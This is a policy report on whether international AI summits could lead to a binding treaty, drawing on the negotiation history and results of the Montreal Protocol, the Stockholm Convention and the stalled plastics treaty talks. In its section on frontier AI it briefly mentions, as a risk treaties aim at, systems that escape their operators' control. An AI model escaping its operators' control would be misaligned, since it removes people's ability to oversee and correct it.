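# Whether international summits can produce binding AI treaties: the Montreal Protocol and the Stockholm Convention as precedents

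## What makes an agreement binding, and what summits do

The Montreal Protocol (1987) and the Stockholm Convention (2001) are treaties on chemicals. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments phased out most substances that destroy the ozone layer. Under the Stockholm Convention, they ban or restrict toxic chemicals that last for years and travel far from where they are released. Writers on technology policy look to environmental treaties for models. The Stimson Center's essay *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) discusses what cyber security could borrow from the ozone treaty. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, updated in February 2025, compares the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) with the climate treaties.

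Governments have held international summits on AI since 2023, and this report asks whether they can lead to a treaty that binds the countries where companies build the most capable systems. One approach is to identify the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol and the Stockholm Convention possible and effective, then check whether AI meets them. The candidates include scientific agreement about the danger, a workable definition of what is to be controlled, an industry with substitutes to sell, reasons for reluctant countries to join, and a way to detect violations. Two successes can show which conditions were present but not which were necessary, so an unmet condition is a reason to doubt that an AI treaty will work but doesn't prove that it can't.

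### Ozone, persistent pollutants and frontier AI

Ozone is a form of oxygen, and a thin layer of it high in the atmosphere filters out most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation. With less ozone overhead, people get more cataracts and skin cancers and some have weaker immune responses, as the Stimson Center recounts; plants and marine life are harmed too. The main cause of ozone loss was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which chemists invented in 1928 to replace more hazardous refrigerants. By the middle of the century, manufacturers used them in air conditioners, plastics and hairspray. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe to use at home but also let them last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and emerges intact, so it can destroy more.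 The gases mix around the globe, so a country that stops using CFCs still loses ozone because of other countries' emissions.

Persistent organic pollutants (POPs) are carbon-based chemicals such as the insecticide DDT and the polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) once common in electrical equipment. They are an international problem because they are toxic, they resist breakdown, they build up in living tissue, and air, water and migrating animals carry them across borders. The preamble of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (2001), in the Centre for International Law's text, lists all four properties. Concentrations rise at each step up the food chain, so Arctic peoples are at particular risk from their traditional foods, although much of the contamination comes from far away.

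Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers build these systems in large data centres by processing data with an enormous number of calculations, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The resulting software can write text and computer code and carry out tasks with little supervision. Harvard International Review divides the risks into intentional misuse, such as deepfakes and disinformation, and accidental harm, which arises because people have limited ability to understand or control how AI systems reach their decisions. Proposals for a treaty on frontier AI mostly concern severe risks of both kinds: systems that help someone build a weapon or attack computer networks, and systems that escape their operators' control. Some people think frontier AI could cause human extinction, while others think such fears are exaggerated and expect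 regulation to do more harm than good by holding back new firms.

### From mandate to entry into force

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which dates from 1969 and came into force in 1980, sets out the rules for making treaties. Its rules are largely based on what states were already doing, so they carry weight even with countries that never joined it, including the United States. It is separate from the 1985 Vienna convention on ozone.

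Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed ...". Whether a text qualifies depends on whether the governments intended to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. That intention can be hard to establish, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. Most texts titled "declaration" are not treaties, and according to the guide, governments often choose the word to signal that they are stating aspirations and accepting no legal duties. But the Joint Declaration of 1984, in which Britain and China settled the future of Hong Kong, is a treaty.

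A company's pledge is not a treaty, because only states and international organisations with treaty-making power can conclude one. If an AI developer promises to test its models before release, the promise creates no obligation under international law, even if it is precise and made alongside a head of government. Any legal force the pledge has comes from a country's domestic law, which that country can change alone.

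A treaty usually begins with a mandate, a decision by an existing body to open negotiations on a stated subject. For both precedents, that body was the Governing Council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which asked in 1981 for work to start on an ozone convention and called in 1997 for international action on persistent organic pollutants. Neither mandate came from a meeting of national leaders. Some mandates lead first to a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves specific duties to later treaties called protocols. The Montreal Protocol is a protocol to the ozone convention of 1985.

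Delegations then negotiate a text and adopt it, which fixes the wording. An international conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Elsewhere, every state that helped draw up the text must consent. Adoption does not make the treaty binding, and for most large treaties neither does signature. However, under Article 18 of the 1969 convention, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

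A state normally signs a treaty first and consents to be bound by it later, through a formal act called ratification. The gap between the two is meant to give governments time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that did not sign in time can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

Even a ratified treaty may not take effect immediately, because most large treaties enter into force only when enough states have joined. Drafters can also require that certain kinds of state be among them. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed 55 states that together produced 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Such a threshold protects the first states to join from carrying the burden alone, but it also gives the largest emitters great power to delay the treaty.

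From then on the treaty binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. Under Article 34, it creates no obligations for other states without their consent. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment also binds only the parties that accept it. So two-thirds of the world's governments could adopt an AI treaty over the objections of the United States or China, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it consented.

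### Three meanings of "binding"

People who call an agreement binding may mean that it is law for the states that joined it, that its wording is exact enough to tell when a state has broken it, or that a state that breaks it faces consequences. Agreements have some of these features without the others more often than one might expect.

The 1985 ozone convention was legally binding but imprecise. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), an attempt to measure how law-like international arrangements are, classes it as high on obligation and low on precision. The convention's drafters put most of its commitments in general or merely encouraging language, which made it hard to violate. The Montreal Protocol, adopted two years later, was also binding, but it added exact rules.

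The reverse case is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Cold War blocs agreed on principles of security and human rights. It was explicitly not legally binding, yet Abbott and colleagues rate it moderately precise. The international lawyer Daniel Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, counts the Act among the most successful human rights instruments. He credits its regular review conferences, which drew attention to the Soviet bloc's record and gave campaigners inside those countries a focus for organising.

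Enforcement can exist without a legal obligation. Bodansky's example is the Pelly Amendment, a United States law that provides for trade sanctions against countries that undermine an international conservation programme, whether or not they have violated any legal rule. Many treaties, by contrast, are legally binding but contain no sanctions and no role for a court.

Experts mix these up too. After the 2015 Paris conference, Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, wrote that a treaty must contain enforceable rules with sanctions for non-compliance, and that the Paris Agreement was therefore "essentially a statement of good intentions". Bodansky replies that the agreement is a treaty, that it creates legal duties, and that enforcement was never part of the definition. (Slaughter also co-wrote, with four others, *The Concept of Legalization*, which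 expressly rejects the idea that law requires a coercive enforcer.) Bodansky is right on the law, but the mistake reflects a real worry. People who want a binding AI treaty usually want all three things at once, and a text can meet the legal definition of a treaty without changing a developer's behaviour at all.

Bodansky gives several reasons why legal force might be worth pursuing even without guaranteed enforcement. Ratification usually requires a legislature's approval, so it shows more domestic commitment than a statement that a president can make alone. Officials may feel obliged to follow a treaty because it is law. Breaking a treaty also damages a state's reputation more than breaking a political promise, because other governments judge it more harshly. Finally, domestic campaigners and civil servants can cite a treaty in their arguments.

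The argument against making an agreement legally binding is that governments are more careful about what they sign when it will bind them, so fewer states may join or their promises may be weaker. In the Paris Agreement negotiations, the European Union wanted to legally require each country to implement its national climate plan. The United States answered that this could reduce both the number of participants and the ambition of the plans. Bodansky found no empirical study that settled the question, but he thinks it arguable that far fewer countries would have made emissions pledges under the Copenhagen Accord, the political agreement from the 2009 climate conference, if those pledges had been legally binding.

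I think the trade-off is sharper for AI than for climate, because so few countries host frontier developers that losing one of those countries could defeat the treaty's purpose.

### What summits can do

A treaty can involve three kinds of meeting. A summit gathers heads of state, heads of government or ministers for a few days and usually ends in a political statement. At a negotiating conference, delegations with instructions from their governments work through a legal text and adopt it. A Conference of the Parties is the regular meeting where states that have joined a treaty make decisions under it. One event can be more than one of these. The 2015 Paris meeting was both a Conference of the Parties to the 1992 UN climate convention and the negotiating conference for a new treaty.

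The law of treaties allows leaders to make a treaty on the spot. Under Article 7 of the 1969 convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can perform every act in the making of a treaty without showing any authorisation, and under Article 12 a signature alone binds a state if the text says so. Governments mostly use signature alone for routine agreements between two countries. Using it for something larger is difficult in practice because someone must write the text beforehand and many governments need approval at home before they can commit.

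A meeting of senior politicians can make decisions that negotiators lack the authority to make, such as setting a mandate. At the Durban climate conference of 2011, one side wanted a new treaty and India wanted to keep a weaker outcome possible. The conference overran by more than 36 hours and ended with a mandate for "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". Both sides could accept the last phrase because nobody could say with authority what it meant. Bodansky, who took part in some of the later informal talks, writes that the ambiguity lasted for years, but that by early 2015 the negotiators had come to presume they were writing a treaty, though no one had formally decided it.

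Politicians can also break a deadlock. In 1995 the parties to the climate convention agreed in Berlin to negotiate what became the Kyoto Protocol, but left open whether its emissions targets would be legally binding. A year later, in Geneva, a large majority adopted a ministerial declaration that called for binding targets. The declaration had no legal force and lacked unanimous support, but it shaped the protocol, which included binding targets.

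Summits can also announce a result, which is useful for publicity but risky when the result has little substance. Many people had expected the 2009 Copenhagen summit to produce a new treaty and were bitterly disappointed by the accord. A year later, at Cancún, the parties brought the accord's main elements into the UN climate process through decisions that were not legally binding, and these were warmly received.

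These examples all come from conferences inside an existing treaty system, which had a mandate to renew and negotiators who would meet again in a few months. A free-standing leaders' summit has much less to build on. Abbott and colleagues put the Group of Seven, the yearly meeting of leaders of large industrial democracies, in the lowest category of their table, alongside spheres of influence and the balance of power. It scores low on obligation, precision and the authority it delegates to others. A statement from such a summit becomes the start of a treaty only if another body takes it up and opens negotiations.

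Leaders rarely draft legal text, and under some treaties the timetable makes it nearly impossible. A new protocol to the climate convention, for instance, must be circulated six months before the meeting that adopts it. Drafting also requires attention to single words. In a treaty, "shall" generally creates a legal duty and "should" a recommendation. The last issue the Paris conference settled was one verb in Article 4.4, on emissions targets for developed countries. The draft mistakenly said "shall" where the negotiators had intended "should". The American delegation needed the correction because a binding target would arguably have gone beyond what the president could accept without the Senate's consent.

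## How the two chemical treaties were negotiated

Civil servants, lawyers and scientists wrote most of both treaties in meetings that UNEP convened. The ozone negotiators first produced a convention that set no limits on any chemical, then a protocol with exact limits two and a half years later. The negotiators on persistent organic pollutants wrote controls directly into a single treaty.

### The Vienna Convention of 1985

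In 1980, the year before UNEP's Governing Council issued its ozone mandate, Norway hosted officials from Canada, Denmark, West Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United States and the European Commission. According to the Stimson Center, they decided there to push for a convention. Sweden then made the proposal that led the council to set up a negotiating group.

UNEP's record shows that the Ad Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts first met in Stockholm on 20–28 January 1982. It held four sessions in all, some split into two meetings months apart. Andersen and Sarma's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2002), the UN's history of the ozone treaties, dates the first specific proposal to control CFCs, made by the Nordic countries, to 1983. Canada and the United States later supported it, and the supporters became known as the Toronto Group, after the city where they met in 1984.

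The Toronto Group wanted every country to stop using CFCs in non-essential spray cans. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, wanted a ceiling on the capacity of CFC factories. Each side was proposing what it had already done. The United States and some Nordic states had banned CFCs in most aerosols years earlier, as The Foreign Service Journal (2010) recounts, so a worldwide ban would have cost them almost nothing but deprived European manufacturers of a large market. The Community had already capped its own capacity, and its factories were running well below the cap, so output could have grown for years under its plan. The Toronto Group's plan also left room for growth, because it didn't cover refrigeration, foams and solvents.

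Because the negotiators couldn't agree on substantive obligations, they settled for a framework. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted on 22 March 1985, commits its parties to conduct research, exchange information and cooperate on "agreed measures, procedures and standards" that later protocols would contain. It sets up a secretariat and a Conference of the Parties but doesn't require parties to reduce production of any chemical.

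The same conference also passed a resolution that turned out to matter more. According to *Ozone diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on the 1991 book of the same name by the American negotiator Richard Benedick, the United States and its allies introduced it at the last moment. It authorised UNEP to hold a workshop on the causes of ozone loss and the costs of controls, and then to reopen negotiations, with 1987 as the target for a legally binding protocol. European industry opposed the resolution, and many governments were lukewarm. It passed with help from three members of the Community (Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands) and under pressure from Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran UNEP.

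The ozone case is less clear evidence than people often claim that a framework convention is a good first step, because the Vienna Convention bound nobody while governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol. It entered into force on 22 September 1988, a year after the protocol was complete. The governments were acting on the resolution, which created no legal duty but named an organiser, a subject and a deadline. The convention did help by giving the protocol a parent treaty with ready-made institutions, and by letting governments leave Vienna with a signed agreement rather than having to explain a failure.

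### From the workshops to Montreal

UNEP held the workshop in two parts, in Rome in May 1986 and in Leesburg, Virginia, on 8–12 September. Delegates compared estimates of future CFC use and the likely effects of different controls, but they didn't bargain at either meeting. For the first time, industry representatives took part as more than observers. By this point British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, although nobody had yet established its cause. The Foreign Service Journal credits Benedick with using Leesburg to persuade sceptical American companies that the threat was real and that they should accept an international agreement. The magazine belongs to the American diplomats' association, so its account may overstate his role.

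Formal talks resumed in Geneva on 1–5 December 1986. The group's task, according to the title of UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), was "a Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons". The United States no longer focused on spray cans and now proposed a freeze followed by deep cuts in all uses, while the Community still preferred to limit production to about current levels. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients*, the American delegation reported that every regional bloc accepted the need for new near-term controls, and that differences over their scope, strictness and timing had narrowed.

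After a second session in Vienna in February 1987, the group met again in Geneva on 27–30 April for what Andersen and Sarma call the "breakthrough" session. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that experts from more than 30 countries agreed in principle to freeze CFCs in 1990 at 1986 levels and to cut emissions by 20 per cent by 1992. American experts complained that this did not go far enough, but the dispute between the two blocs had shifted in two years from what kind of rule to have to how large a cut to make.

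Tolba did much of the work between sessions. He announced that governments would sign a protocol in the autumn of 1987, held private, informal talks, and based his own proposals on what the most difficult delegates told him in confidence. In Washington, some members of Ronald Reagan's administration thought the proposed cuts too costly. Reagan settled the dispute in June 1987 by approving a position that kept the deep cuts.

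The Montreal conference in September was the last round. The American alternate chief negotiator there recalls, in an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), that the United States in effect had two delegations. One negotiated the article on controls with blanks for the target year and the percentage, while Benedick spent most of his time in a back room arguing over what those should be. Ministers took part in the final three days, when Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, arrived.

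The text they adopted on 16 September 1987 required parties to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by 50 per cent from mid-1998. Parties also had to freeze their consumption of three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, a few years after the CFC freeze. The 50 per cent cut was a compromise between the Americans, who had hoped for a near-total phase-out, and the Europeans, who had offered little more than a freeze in Geneva the previous winter.

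Several smaller bargains brought in particular governments. The European Community's members could meet the consumption limits jointly, so one could use more if another used less. The Soviet Union could count factories already under construction in its five-year plan. Developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals could delay the controls for ten years. A first-person account on the website of the Green Party of Canada credits New Zealand's environment minister with the compromise that ended a final deadlock, and criticizes delegates for arguing about market advantage while the ozone layer thinned. The account is a partisan source for the minister's role, but its criticism fits the bargains in the treaty.

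Twenty-four states and the European Community signed that day. Under Article 16, the protocol could enter into force only after at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 had ratified it. The Vienna Convention also had to be in force, and the date could be no earlier than 1 January 1989. Like the Paris Agreement's threshold, the two-thirds rule gave the largest countries power to delay. The United States had something close to a veto because it accounted for about a third of world consumption, and without it almost every other significant consumer would have had to ratify. The protocol met all the conditions in time to take effect on the earliest date allowed.

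### The Stockholm Convention

The talks on persistent organic pollutants began in May 1995, when UNEP's Governing Council called for an assessment of 12 substances, later nicknamed the "dirty dozen" (Chasek, 2025). Eight were pesticides, including DDT, and two were industrial chemicals, PCBs and hexachlorobenzene. The other two, dioxins and furans, form unintentionally when people burn waste. The council asked the Intergovernmental Forum on Chemical Safety, an advisory body of governments, to recommend what to do. In June 1996 the forum concluded that the problem required a legally binding treaty.

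The council then issued the negotiating mandate in February 1997. It created a committee open to all governments and instructed the committee to prepare a binding instrument "beginning with the 12 POPs". This settled whether the result would be law and what it would cover at the start, questions that can take years to resolve. Rich countries had also already banned or heavily restricted most of the 12, which made it easier for them to agree.

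The committee met five times, from June 1998 in Montreal to December 2000 in Johannesburg. Three disputes took up much of its time.

The first concerned DDT. Environmental groups wanted to end its use, while public health experts and malarial countries objected that spraying it on the inside walls of houses was one of the cheapest ways to save lives. Negotiators put it in Annex B, which lists chemicals to be restricted, rather than Annex A, which lists those to be eliminated. Countries may still make and use DDT against disease-carrying insects if they follow World Health Organization guidelines and list themselves in a public register, and the parties review the need for it at least every three years. The exception has lasted, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Can Global Chemicals Governance Help Phaseouts in Other Sectors?* (2022) still uses DDT as its example of a hazardous chemical without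 an equally affordable replacement.

Funding was harder to agree on. Developing countries wanted a dedicated fund like the one the Montreal Protocol's parties had created in 1990. Donors preferred the Global Environment Facility, which already existed and over which they had more control. The convention names the facility as its main funding body "on an interim basis", which allowed each side to claim it had not lost.

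The last dispute was over precaution, the idea that governments should be able to act before the science is certain. The European Union wanted it in the operative rules. The United States and some other exporters feared that it would become an excuse for trade barriers. In the end the drafters mentioned the precautionary approach in the statement of objectives, borrowing its wording from the 1992 Rio Declaration. They also required the Conference of the Parties to decide on new chemicals "in a precautionary manner", but did not define the phrase.

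Officials on the committee completed the text of the Stockholm Convention in Johannesburg. Five months later, ministers and other representatives met in Stockholm on 22–23 May 2001 and adopted and signed it.

The convention needed 50 ratifications, regardless of how much of the chemicals those countries made. It entered into force on 17 May 2004, 90 days after the fiftieth. President George W. Bush publicly endorsed the treaty in April 2001 and his government signed it the next month, but the United States has not ratified it because Congress has never passed the necessary changes to American chemical and pesticide law. Legislators disagreed chiefly about how the country should handle chemicals that the parties added later. The United States is the only very large state that signed but has not ratified; Russia ratified in 2011 and Italy in 2022.

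Stockholm's rule simply counts ratifications, so no single country can hold up the treaty, but it may enter into force without a country that matters. Montreal's weighted rule carries the opposite risk, that a single country can hold up the treaty. An AI treaty that weighted ratifications by computing power would give the United States, and perhaps China, a veto, while one that only counted them could enter into force without either country.

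### How long it took, and what politicians contributed

| Treaty | Mandate | Text adopted | Months from mandate to text | In force | Months from text to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | May 1981 | March 1985 | 46 | September 1988 | 42 |
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | September 1987 | 30 | January 1989 | 16 |
| Stockholm Convention | February 1997 | May 2001 | 51 | May 2004 | 36 |
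| Plastics treaty | March 2022 | none by December 2026 | 57 so far | – | – |

The formal negotiations for the Montreal Protocol took nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987, and its admirers often cite that figure. But many of the same governments had been arguing about CFCs since 1982, and more than seven and a half years passed between the first mandate in 1981 and the first binding controls. That longer period is the better guide to how long an AI treaty would take at Montreal's speed.

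Politicians had little to do with drafting either text. At Montreal they helped to close the bargain over a year and a percentage. They could do this because officials had reduced the dispute to a few points that a minister could understand and decide in three days, though an official, Benedick, still did much of the arguing. The ministers' arrival probably mattered as a deadline as much as anything, because it is embarrassing to end a conference without a result when ministers are present.

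Leaders had more influence at home. Reagan's decision in June 1987 let American negotiators keep pressing for deep cuts. After the conference he became the first head of state to endorse the protocol, as Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee, and the Senate approved it unanimously. Bush endorsed the Stockholm Convention, but that didn't get it through Congress. The strength of the two presidents' endorsements mattered less than the legal and industry conditions each treaty faced. The ozone treaty fitted into the existing American regulatory system, and American producers had come to prefer a worldwide rule to a national one. The Stockholm Convention needed new legislation, which Congress couldn't agree on.

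### The same route, stalled: the plastics talks

Two successes are little evidence of how often this route fails. The plastics treaty talks are a good test because their institutions are nearly the same. The UN Environment Assembly, which replaced UNEP's Governing Council, gave the mandate, and UNEP serves as the negotiating committee's secretariat.

Ministers were involved early. Ecuador, Germany, Ghana and Vietnam convened a ministerial conference in September 2021, where Peru and Rwanda gathered support for a resolution to open negotiations. In March 2022 the assembly adopted a mandate for a legally binding instrument that would address "the full life cycle of plastic", to be written in about two years.

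The mandate's reference to the life cycle of plastic became the main problem. Roughly 100 countries take it to include production and want the treaty to limit how much new plastic the world makes. Oil and gas producers such as Saudi Arabia, for whom plastic is a growing market, want a treaty about waste and have argued from the start that the mandate doesn't cover production. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) records that some delegates admitted in private sessions that they were defending a legal and political definition of the life cycle, not a scientific one.

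The mandates for the Montreal and Stockholm talks had prevented this kind of dispute by naming the substances to be covered, CFCs and the 12 pollutants. The ambiguity of the Durban climate mandate had been useful, but it concerned only the legal form of the result. In the plastics talks, governments disagreed about the subject and argued again at every session about what they were there to do.

### What consensus did

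Rule 38 in UNEP's *Draft rules of procedure for the work of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* (2024) follows a common UN formula, under which members must make every effort to reach consensus and, if that fails, decide by a two-thirds vote. According to Down To Earth's *INC-2 decides Open-Ended Working Group; may delay negotiations*, the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol and of the 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury had the same fallback.

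At the second session, in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia challenged the voting rule with support from Iran, India, Brazil and China. It refused to go on until the committee put the rule in brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. The dispute used up two of the five days, according to Bryce's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* (2026). It ended with a statement that if anyone invoked the rule before its formal adoption, members would "recall this lack of agreement". The rule still exists on paper, but a chair who used it would face an immediate challenge.

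From then on, a government that preferred no treaty could block one by continuing to object, even if it had no allies and had persuaded nobody. Delegates treated consensus as unanimity, although in principle it means only that nobody objects strongly enough to block a decision, which leaves room for countries that are merely unhappy. The majority could either weaken the text until the last opponent accepted it or end the talks without a treaty.

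Negotiators met in Geneva in August 2025 to finish a plastics treaty, after what was supposed to be the last session, in Busan, South Korea, had failed the previous December. Delegates from 183 countries spent more than a week in four working groups, where they added far more text than they removed. One of the groups' leaders compared the result to a Christmas tree, with brackets even in the titles of articles. On 13 August the chair, Luis Vayas of Ecuador, abruptly closed the groups and issued his own text. It contained no limits on production and no controls on hazardous chemicals in plastics, presumably because the opponents would never accept them. This time the majority refused. He circulated a revision just before one in the morning on 15 August, and about four hours later delegates learned that there was no agreement.

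Vayas had tried something close to Tolba's method, but Tolba wrote his drafts after long private talks with the delegates most likely to object. Vayas's draft surprised even the diplomats running his working groups. On the last full day, about 15 countries had put together a package on production, finance, products and decision-making, and Japan complained afterwards that the chair's final text didn't properly reflect it. Vayas resigned two months later. Better management might have saved that package, but it probably wouldn't have changed Saudi Arabia's interest in selling more plastic.

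Seventy ministers and deputy ministers came to Geneva too, and attended informal round tables while officials worked on the text. Ministers at Montreal had two blanks to fill, but almost all of the Geneva draft was still in dispute. It contained hundreds of bracketed passages, too many for ministers to settle in a few days.

### Where the plastics talks stand

The committee met on 7 February 2026 to elect officers, and chose Julio Cordano of Chile as chair. Since then it has held only informal meetings of heads of delegation, in Nairobi in the summer and in Bangkok in late September. Cordano has written an "aid to negotiations", a document with no formal status that sets out options for each article. A revised version appeared around the start of December.

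It includes optional wording that would exclude either plastic production or production levels from the treaty's scope. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* (2026) reports that environmental groups have attacked this as a concession to industry. The United States, which had earlier shown some support for production cuts, now opposes any limit. The European Union says it can't accept a treaty that deals only with waste. Formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027, five years after the mandate. Cordano told The New Indian Express, in *Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*, that he aims for a final agreement there and still expects to reach it by consensus. The governments' stated positions don't suggest that the gap over production has closed.

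David Azoulay of the Center for International Environmental Law told Bryce that the talks would have come much closer to a treaty if a vote had been possible, because governments negotiate seriously when they might lose one. Fernando Tormos-Aponte of the Just Transition Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental justice groups, worries that outvoted countries would leave. Alexandra Harrington, who chairs a plastics task force at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, accepts that some might, but thinks an early vote would at least have shown which governments were negotiating in good faith. Without a vote, the majority may weaken a treaty to satisfy governments that never ratify it.

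Harrington's point is persuasive for plastics, where a treaty among willing countries could still do some good. If the large importers restricted what they bought, producers outside the treaty would lose customers. Some supporters already want to write such a treaty outside the UN process. Switzerland's lead negotiator has suggested moving some measures into the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which allows votes. Outvoting a country works less well when the treaty depends on what that country does inside its borders, as an AI treaty would depend on what the United States and China do.

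## What the two chemical treaties achieved

### Ozone since 1987

In 1986 the world used about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs, according to UNEP's figures, which weight each chemical by how much ozone it can destroy. In 2006 it used about 35,000 tonnes. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the phase-out of all the banned substances, including CFCs, at nearly 99 per cent.

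The atmosphere responds much more slowly, because a molecule of CFC-12, one of the most common types, lasts about a century. Concentrations over the Antarctic peaked around 2000. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Ozone itself is recovering at different speeds in different places. Over the northern middle latitudes it is still 2 per cent below its 1964–1980 average, according to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026), an article on WMO's latest ozone bulletin.

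The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to what the Montreal Protocol has achieved. Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono en la* (2026) reports that the hole averaged 25 million square kilometres at its height in 2026, the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements. A year earlier it had been the fifth smallest since 1992. The difference was mostly due to weather. An unusually strong ring of winds around the Antarctic trapped cold air, in which chlorine destroys ozone fastest. The NASA scientist Paul Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

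WMO and UNEP publish a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if governments kept their current policies. Those are still the latest dates from a complete assessment. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, a page by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, schedules the next core report for the end of 2026. The Antarctic recovery may be later than projected. The Pulse of NH reported in November that researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s, but Newsbomb's *Η τρύπα του όζοντος το 2026 και η πορεία προς το 2060* (2026), an article on European Space Agency data from later that month, still gives the 2060s.

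One known cause of delay lies in the treaty's own text. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, known as feedstocks. Governments assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would leak and that this use would decline. A study in *Nature Communications* from April 2026, which Down To Earth describes, found that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent leaks. At current rates the leaks would delay recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years, with a range of six to eleven. (The study puts that recovery at about 2073. It evidently uses a different measure of recovery from the one behind the 2040 date, so the length of the delay is more useful than the year.)

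### The world without controls

Scientists estimate what the controls prevented by simulating an atmosphere without them. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), by Newman, Oman and colleagues, simulates the atmosphere to 2065 with ozone-depleting substances growing by 3 per cent a year. In the model, chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another, so ozone loss cools the stratosphere, and that cooling changes how much more ozone is lost.

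By 2020 the simulated world had 17 per cent less ozone than in 1980, and by 2065 it had 67 per cent less. The ozone holes over the poles lasted all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then collapsed to almost nothing within five years, because the air there had become cold enough for the ozone-destroying reactions that now occur only near the poles. By 2060 summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes.

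The simulation behind these figures removes every regulation, including those countries adopted on their own, so the Montreal Protocol can't be credited with the whole difference, although it often is. The simulation also assumes that nobody would have reacted for eight decades, which is hard to believe given that skin would have been burning twice as fast. Shorter simulations depend less on that assumption. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield et al., 2015) simulated uncontrolled growth in the chemicals under the weather that actually occurred. It found that the Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013 and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011.

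CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the phase-out slowed global warming, although few negotiators in 1987 were thinking about that. The International Institute for Sustainable Development reports an estimate that the protocol's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050. The later Kigali Amendment, which covers some CFC substitutes, should avoid another 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100.

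The climate estimates raise the same problem of attribution. *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders et al., 2007) tried to address it by modelling two sets of scenarios. In the first, nobody responded to the 1974 paper in which the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first warned that CFCs would destroy ozone. In the second, people responded, but there was no protocol in 1987. Emissions were far higher in the first set, so the scientific warning, the boycotts of spray cans and the early national bans had already prevented a great deal of emissions before Montreal. Even so, the protocol's own contribution by 2010 was five to six times the cut that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change aimed for in its first period.

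### Persistent pollutants since 2004

Parties to the Stockholm Convention rely on a global monitoring plan that tracks the chemicals mainly in air and in people. They have nothing like the ozone treaty's annual production figures. To measure the chemicals in people, the World Health Organization and UNEP coordinate breast milk surveys, in which a country collects milk from about 50 mothers and mixes it into one sample.

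The results for the original 12 pollutants are mostly good. DDT in milk has fallen by more than half since the early 2000s in many of the countries that have sampled more than once, and PCBs and dioxins have fallen too. Air measurements show slower progress. Wong and colleagues (2021) reviewed 25 years of Arctic air monitoring and found that most of the older pollutants were declining, but that hexachlorobenzene was level or rising at some stations.

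But these declines started decades before the convention. Norén and Meironyté (2000) studied stored milk from Swedish mothers, going back to the late 1960s and early 1970s. Concentrations of organochlorine pollutants, the group that includes DDT and PCBs, had halved every 4 to 17 years, depending on the chemical. The study appeared a year before governments adopted the treaty, so the declines it found were due to restrictions in Sweden and neighbouring countries. A graph that begins in 2004 would show the later part of the same decline, which a reader could easily mistake for an effect of the treaty.

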